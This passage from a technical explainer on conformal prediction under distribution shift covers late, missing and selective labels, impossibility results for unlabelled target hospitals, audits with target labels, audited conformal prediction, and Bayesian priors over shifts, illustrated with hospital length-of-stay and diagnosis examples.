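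Earlier versions of the paper also left out a condition in the theorem behind the weighted martingale, and Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations in which the p-values were not independent. The corrected theorem requires that a new case not depend on the order of the earlier ones. The false-alarm bound still assumes correct weights, so a poor estimate of the density ratio can set off an alarm when the model is working well. WATCH also stops adding cases to the calibration set once it starts adapting, which exposes it to the sampling error described above.

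### Late, missing and selective labels

ACI updates its level after every case, but Gibbs and Candès note that in many applications outcomes arrive late or in large batches, and they leave those settings open. A fixed delay weakens the long-run guarantee but does not remove it. If each outcome arrives d cases late, the level can fall below zero while up to d misses are still unreported, so it can overshoot by about d + 1 steps instead of one. For d = 100 and γ = 0.005, the bound on the gap between the average miss rate and its target rises from 181/T to 281/T, where T now counts the outcomes received. The delay does more harm at the start. At the second hospital, the outcomes of about 29 of the first 100 patients would fall outside their intervals before ACI could make its first update.

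Delay is harder to handle for lengths of stay, because short stays become known first. If a new policy keeps patients in hospital longer, the earliest outcomes come from those who still left quickly. The hospital then records too few misses, and ACI may narrow the intervals when it should widen them. The hospital can avoid most of this problem by recording a miss as soon as a stay exceeds the upper end of its interval.

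If labels are missing at random, ACI can skip the unlabelled cases, and the only harm is slower adaptation. Selectively missing labels are more dangerous. Suppose the second hospital learns the outcomes of all its group A patients but none from group B, who finish their treatment elsewhere. ACI will settle near a threshold of 1.64 days, which covers 90% of group A and 42% of group B. Coverage will be 90% among the recorded outcomes but only 66% among all patients, lower than the 71% it would have been without adaptation.

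If a hospital knows each patient's probability π of being followed up, and π is never zero, it can correct for selection by counting each observed miss as 1/π misses and every other case as zero. For π = 0.1, one observed miss counts as ten, so the step size has to be much smaller to keep the intervals stable, which makes the method react more slowly. If group B has no follow-up, weighting cannot make up for its missing outcomes.

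The same gaps affect monitoring. The input martingale in WATCH needs no labels, so it can detect a change in the mix of patients immediately, but it can't detect a concept shift. The label martingale has to wait for outcomes. Its average detection time on the medical spending data was 116 cases, and a label delay of 100 cases would nearly double that. With selective labels, it tests only the patients whose outcomes arrive, so it could raise an alarm because the hospital changed its follow-up policy, or fail to raise one when the predictions for group B are failing.

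## What cannot be guaranteed about an unseen target

If no outcomes ever arrive from the second hospital, an adaptive method has nothing to learn from. The developer has only the first hospital's labelled records and the second hospital's unlabelled ones. The weighting methods described earlier work with these data, but each adds an assumption about how the two hospitals are related. A short argument shows that, without such an assumption, no method can use these data to produce informative prediction sets with guaranteed 90% coverage at the second hospital.

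### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose the first hospital treats only adults and the second only children, and a program has to decide whether each patient has appendicitis. Symptoms might point to the same diagnosis in children as in adults (the "same" world), or always to the opposite one (the "reversed" world).

1. The method sees adult records with diagnoses and child records without them.
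2. Both worlds produce these records with the same probabilities, so the method reports any given set for a child equally often in both.
3. Without an assumption that excludes one of the worlds, the guarantee must hold in both. The diagnosis from the same world must be in at least 90% of the sets, and so must the opposite diagnosis.
4. Each diagnosis is therefore missing from at most 10% of the sets, so at least 80% of the sets contain both.

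A method that reaches this minimum gives only one diagnosis to each of the other 20% of children, and half of those diagnoses are wrong in either world. More records don't lower the minimum, because step 2 holds for any number of records. With nine possible diagnoses and nine such worlds, the average set must contain at least 8.1 diagnoses.

The same 80% follows from a partial reversal, such as when the likelier diagnosis is right for 90% of children in one world and 10% in the other. Coverage in both worlds implies coverage in an even mixture of them, where each diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right.

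The target can also include familiar patients, such as adults whose diagnoses follow the old rule. If these adults make up half of the target, all the permitted misses can be among the children. The sets may then miss the correct diagnosis for 20% of children, and at least 60% of the children's sets must contain both diagnoses. If children make up only 10% of patients, the method could give every child an empty set and still have 90% coverage overall, as long as it always covered the adults. If the label rule itself can change, as with the stricter surgeons, adults' diagnoses can also differ between the two worlds.

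### What the records determine

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observable data determines its value. Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, point out that target coverage is not identifiable without further assumptions, because the data contain no target labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a developer can estimate the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with the data, leave a single possible label rule for the target.

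The earlier appendicitis example fails this condition because the same unlabelled records fit both covariate shift and label shift. A program that diagnoses appendicitis in every patient with the symptom pattern is right 72% of the time under covariate shift and 40% under label shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume an unchanged label rule. Methods that assume this would report 72% in both cases.

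*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that an unchanged label rule is not enough to guarantee success when training a classifier for the target. A guarantee also requires that the source and target inputs be similar, and that some classifier in the class being searched do well on both. The paper also describes pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data in which reweighting the source examples greatly helps on one task and badly hurts on the other.

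### Which premise each escape gives up

Every method that gets round the two-worlds argument rejects one of its premises.

| Escape | What changes in the argument | What source labels and target inputs can show |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged label rule, with overlap | No two worlds can label the same input differently | A lack of overlap, but not a changed rule |
| Limit on the size of the shift | Worlds far from the source drop out | That the limit is too low, never that it is high enough |
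| Causal or other invariant structure | Worlds that break the stable relation drop out | Sometimes a violation, never that the relation holds in the target |
| Some target labels | The method sees data that differ between the worlds | Nothing about whether later cases resemble the labelled ones |
| Permission to abstain | The method need not answer for every patient | Which inputs look unfamiliar |
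| Prior over shifts | Coverage need only hold on average over the worlds | Nothing about two worlds with the same records |

Siahkali and colleagues fix in advance a limit on how far the inputs of each class can move. If class frequencies don't change, the distance between the overall source and target input distributions can't exceed this limit. Unlabelled data can therefore show that the limit is too low, but they can't confirm that it is high enough, because two equally common classes could swap places without changing the overall distribution of inputs.

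When the records are consistent with more than one explanation of a shift, causal knowledge can sometimes show which is right. In the appendicitis example, 40% is correct if the disease is rarer at the second hospital but causes the same symptoms. If local doctors instead send patients with the symptom pattern elsewhere, the selection depends only on the symptoms, and 72% is correct. Someone who knows the referral system can say which applies. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) assumes label shift, and *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Regression under Target Shift* (2025) makes the corresponding assumption for numerical outcomes. A relation that has held at five hospitals is more credible than one seen at a single hospital, but it may still fail at a sixth.

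Abstention works well for the children. A program that answers only for adults can have 90% coverage among them, as long as adult diagnoses follow the old rule. Abstention doesn't help with the stricter surgeons, because their patients look exactly like the old ones. The guarantee must also apply to the answered cases alone. If the program declines 70% of patients and the developer counts these as covered, a 10% overall miss rate means coverage of only 67% among the rest. Average coverage can mislead in the same way when many sets list every diagnosis, because such a set is no more informative than an abstention.

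A method can also abstain on a whole target population. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Klivans and colleagues that gives a guarantee only if the source and target samples pass a test designed for the problem.

### An unchanged label rule with finite data

If labels depend on inputs in the same way in the source and the target, and every kind of target input also occurs in the source, target coverage equals a weighted average over the source. Unlimited data would therefore be enough to determine it, but a finite sample can still be too small for a useful guarantee.

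Qiu and colleagues proved this for continuous inputs and outcomes when the density ratio is unknown. If a method keeps the miss rate below α with confidence 1 − β for every pair of distributions satisfying the two assumptions, its sets must include almost any given outcome with probability at least 1 − α − β, whatever the real distribution is. With α = 10% and β = 5%, a hospital stay of 400 days would appear in at least 85% of the sets.

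For example, suppose body temperature is divided into bands so narrow that no two patients fall in the same one. Patients in half of the bands, scattered at random, stay for 3 days, and the others stay for 40. The source contains both kinds of band, while the target contains only one kind. The label rule is the same in both places, and every target band also occurs in the source. But no one can tell from the observed temperatures which kind the target contains, so a prediction set with guaranteed coverage must usually include both 3 and 40 days.

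*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) similarly concludes that a finite-sample guarantee requires knowing either the shift or the label rule, unless the sets may be infinitely large. Both papers therefore use guarantees that become accurate as the sample grows. Qiu and colleagues also require the density ratio to be bounded. Their method reached its intended coverage in a study of HIV risk in South Africa, where the source was urban and rural communities and the target was communities on the edges of cities. The theorem means that a guarantee for a particular sample size needs some assumption about smoothness or structure. It doesn't predict failure in ordinary use, because real label rules are rarely as jagged as the temperature bands.

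Inputs with finitely many values lead to a similar problem when there are very many of them. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the number of examples needed can grow without limit with the number of possible inputs, even if source and target are closely related and a very simple class contains a perfect classifier for the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), learning can fail if the labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples together number fewer than

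√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the tolerated error and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. The 135 yes-or-no symptoms in the Scottish program allow about 4 × 10⁴⁰ combinations. With ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.6 × 10²⁰ records. In the same construction, a single labelled target example would be enough to find a good classifier.

### Past data and the next case

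Test martingales can provide strong evidence against exchangeability, but no test can establish that it will hold for a case that has yet to arrive.

Suppose 10,000 patients have passed through the second hospital without an alarm. The next patient could be exchangeable with them, or the hospital could change how it records diagnoses tomorrow. The first 10,000 records have the same distribution in both cases, so any test based on them is equally likely to raise an alarm in both. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has a 1% chance of detecting tomorrow's change in advance. The next patient's symptoms may reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in the label.

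A long record without alarms is still evidence against changes that would already have shown up. It may also make a sudden change seem less likely to someone who believes the hospital's procedures are stable. The inference from the old records to the next one depends on that belief, which a statistical test can't replace.

### How many target labels are enough

A few labels from the target change the problem, because the data then differ between the two worlds. Nine labelled target patients are enough to give finite 90% sets with marginal coverage.

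Han and colleagues require 90% coverage within every class, which takes many more labels. They begin with a version of the two-worlds argument that also calculates how much larger the prediction sets must be. Suppose 5% of target patients have a perforated ulcer with familiar symptoms, and another 20% have unusual symptoms that the model scores as a poor fit for an ulcer. In one world none of that 20% have an ulcer, and in the other they all do. If they all do, they make up 80% of ulcer patients, so a method with 90% coverage must list "ulcer" for at least 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%, of them. Without target labels, the method must do the same when none of them have an ulcer, which adds an average of at least 0.175 unnecessary diagnoses per patient.

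Their remedy is an audit, a sample of labelled target cases from each class. With K classes and an overall failure probability of at most δ, the threshold for a class with m labels is its k-th smallest score, where k is the smallest number for which

P(Binomial(m, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ/(2K).

If no k up to m satisfies this, the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes the class. The audit therefore has valid coverage with any number of labels, even zero, but a finite threshold requires (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ/(2K). For nine diagnoses, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, that takes 56 labels per diagnosis, or 504 in total. If one diagnosis accounts for 1% of patients and the hospital labels patients as they arrive, it will have to label 5,600 patients on average to find 56 with that diagnosis.

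At 56 labels, the threshold is simply the highest score in the class, which usually makes the sets too large. Keeping coverage in every class between 90% and 95% takes somewhat under 1,000 labels per diagnosis. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many. In general, if ε is the permitted error in the thresholds, Han and colleagues prove that

ε⁻² log K labels per class, or Kε⁻² log K in total,

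are both sufficient and necessary, up to constant factors. The upper bound requires that scores not be too sparse just above the correct threshold. The factor log K is the price of getting all the thresholds right at once. The lower bound applies to the hardest cases and to audits that fix the number of labels per class in advance. A method that chose its next label based on earlier ones might need fewer.

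Their experiments show how much the performance of source labels can vary without an audit. In the table, "one threshold" is ordinary split conformal prediction, and "separate thresholds" uses source labels to calibrate a threshold for each class. The target coverage is 90%. NTU-60 contains recordings of people performing 60 actions, and N-UCLA is a similar collection from another source.

| Shift | Marginal coverage, one threshold | Worst class, one threshold | Worst class, separate thresholds | Mean set size, one → separate |
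|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-60, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| NTU-60 to N-UCLA (5 classes) | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Clip art to real images (65 classes) | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to real images (345 classes) | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

Marginal coverage was 98.1%, but coverage in one class was only 19.2%. Separate thresholds corrected most of that shortfall but made almost no difference for N-UCLA. On the sketches, they improved coverage in the worst class but lowered average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. Han and colleagues observe that the source thresholds alone are not enough to predict which of these outcomes will occur.

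Target labels are more useful than a large source sample only when there are enough of them. For new people in NTU-60, ordinary thresholds set separately for each action worked better in the weakest tenth of classes when based on target labels, but only from about 42 labels per action, or 2,500 in total. The audit's stronger guarantee needed 74 labels per action before all its thresholds were finite. With 149 per action, its prediction sets were still 2.25 times as large as those from ordinary target calibration.

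### Audited conformal prediction

A hospital with a few hundred target labels may not be able to calibrate every class separately. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels to learn where the old model fails. It trains an audit model on part of the target labels, such as half, to predict whether the old model's answer is right. With two classes, this prediction directly gives new class probabilities. If the old model predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that answer a 30% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 30% for tumour and 70% for healthy. Standard conformal prediction on the remaining target labels then sets the threshold.

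This ensures marginal coverage however poor the audit model is. A second version also calibrates for groups defined by the audit score, such as all cases where the estimated chance of a right answer is at most 70%. If the audit model puts some cases in the wrong group, the coverage guarantee for the true group falls to

1 − α − (1 + α) · P(wrong group) / P(true group).

If unreliable cases make up 20% of the target and the audit model puts 4% of all cases in the wrong group, the guarantee for the unreliable cases is only 68%.

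Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on tissue images, using a tumour classifier trained on images from one hospital. In the target, 90% of images came from that hospital and 10% from another, and between 200 and 2,000 target images were labelled. All methods, including ordinary conformal prediction, reached 90% marginal coverage, but ordinary conformal prediction had too little coverage on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited methods raised coverage on those images with sets of similar average size, while retraining the classifier produced overly large sets. This was a fairly mild test, because nine tenths of the target came from the original hospital. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model can be hard to train with very few labels.

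The "unknown shift" in the title is the shift between the old training data and the target. The labelled target cases must still be exchangeable with future target cases, so the method needs new labels whenever the target shifts again.

### A prior over possible shifts

A Bayesian can quantify uncertainty without target labels by assigning probabilities to the possible shifts. For example, a doctor might be 95% sure that symptoms mean the same in children as in adults, and assign the other 5% to the possibility that their meanings are reversed. If the records don't include children's diagnoses, they are equally likely in both cases, so Bayes' rule leaves these probabilities unchanged however many records there are. A prediction set containing only the adult diagnosis then has a 95% posterior probability of being right. Its coverage is 100% if the meanings are the same and 0% if they are reversed,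 and the 95% is an average over the doctor's prior.

Priors over smaller shifts give less extreme results. In patient group A, the model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 day. If stays at the second hospital are longer or shorter by an unknown Δ days, and the developer gives Δ a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 1.5 days, the predictive standard deviation is √(1 + 2.25), or about 1.80 days, and the 90% interval widens from ±1.64 to ±2.97 days.

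| True shift Δ | Coverage of ±1.64 days | Coverage of ±2.97 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 90% | 99.7% |
| 1 day | 74% | 98% |
| 2 days | 36% | 83% |
| 3 days | 9% | 49% |
| 4 days | 1% | 15% |

The wider interval has 90% coverage on average over the prior, but its coverage is not 90% at any hospital in the table. Labels would quickly reduce the prior's influence. If ten labelled patients at the second hospital stayed an average of two days longer than predicted, the interval would move up by 1.9 days and narrow to ±1.72. If Δ were 2, this new interval would have about 91% coverage.

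A Bayesian can reply that the other escapes also require judgement but hide it. Assuming an unchanged label rule amounts to using a prior that puts all its probability on Δ = 0, which is much harder to defend than a prior with a standard deviation of 1.5 days. Setting a limit on the shift means treating every shift within the limit as possible and any larger shift as impossible. Colleagues can see and dispute an explicit prior, and update it when labels arrive. Datta and colleagues also want a full probability model whenever uncertainty is carried from one setting to another.

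A frequentist can accept that judgement is unavoidable and still object to coverage that is averaged over a prior. The second hospital has one value of Δ, and its patients don't benefit from high coverage at hypothetical hospitals where the shift is smaller. If the guarantee instead assumes a limit on the shift, it holds for every shift within that limit, so anyone who accepts the limit can rely on the coverage. Making a prior explicit shows where the answer came from but doesn't make it more likely to be right, and two Bayesians with different priors may never agree, however many unlabelled records they share.

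The disagreement narrows if there is a record of earlier shifts. Suppose the developer has already installed the program at 19 hospitals and measured Δ at each. If the new hospital is exchangeable with these, the chance that its shift is larger than all 19 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can also estimate the prior from the 19 values. Coverage of 90% averaged over that prior then approximates a frequency over real hospitals, which the developer can check at later installations. Both uses of the record assume exchangeability, now between hospitals instead of patients. For a change with no precedent, such as a new disease, the prior rests on judgement alone.
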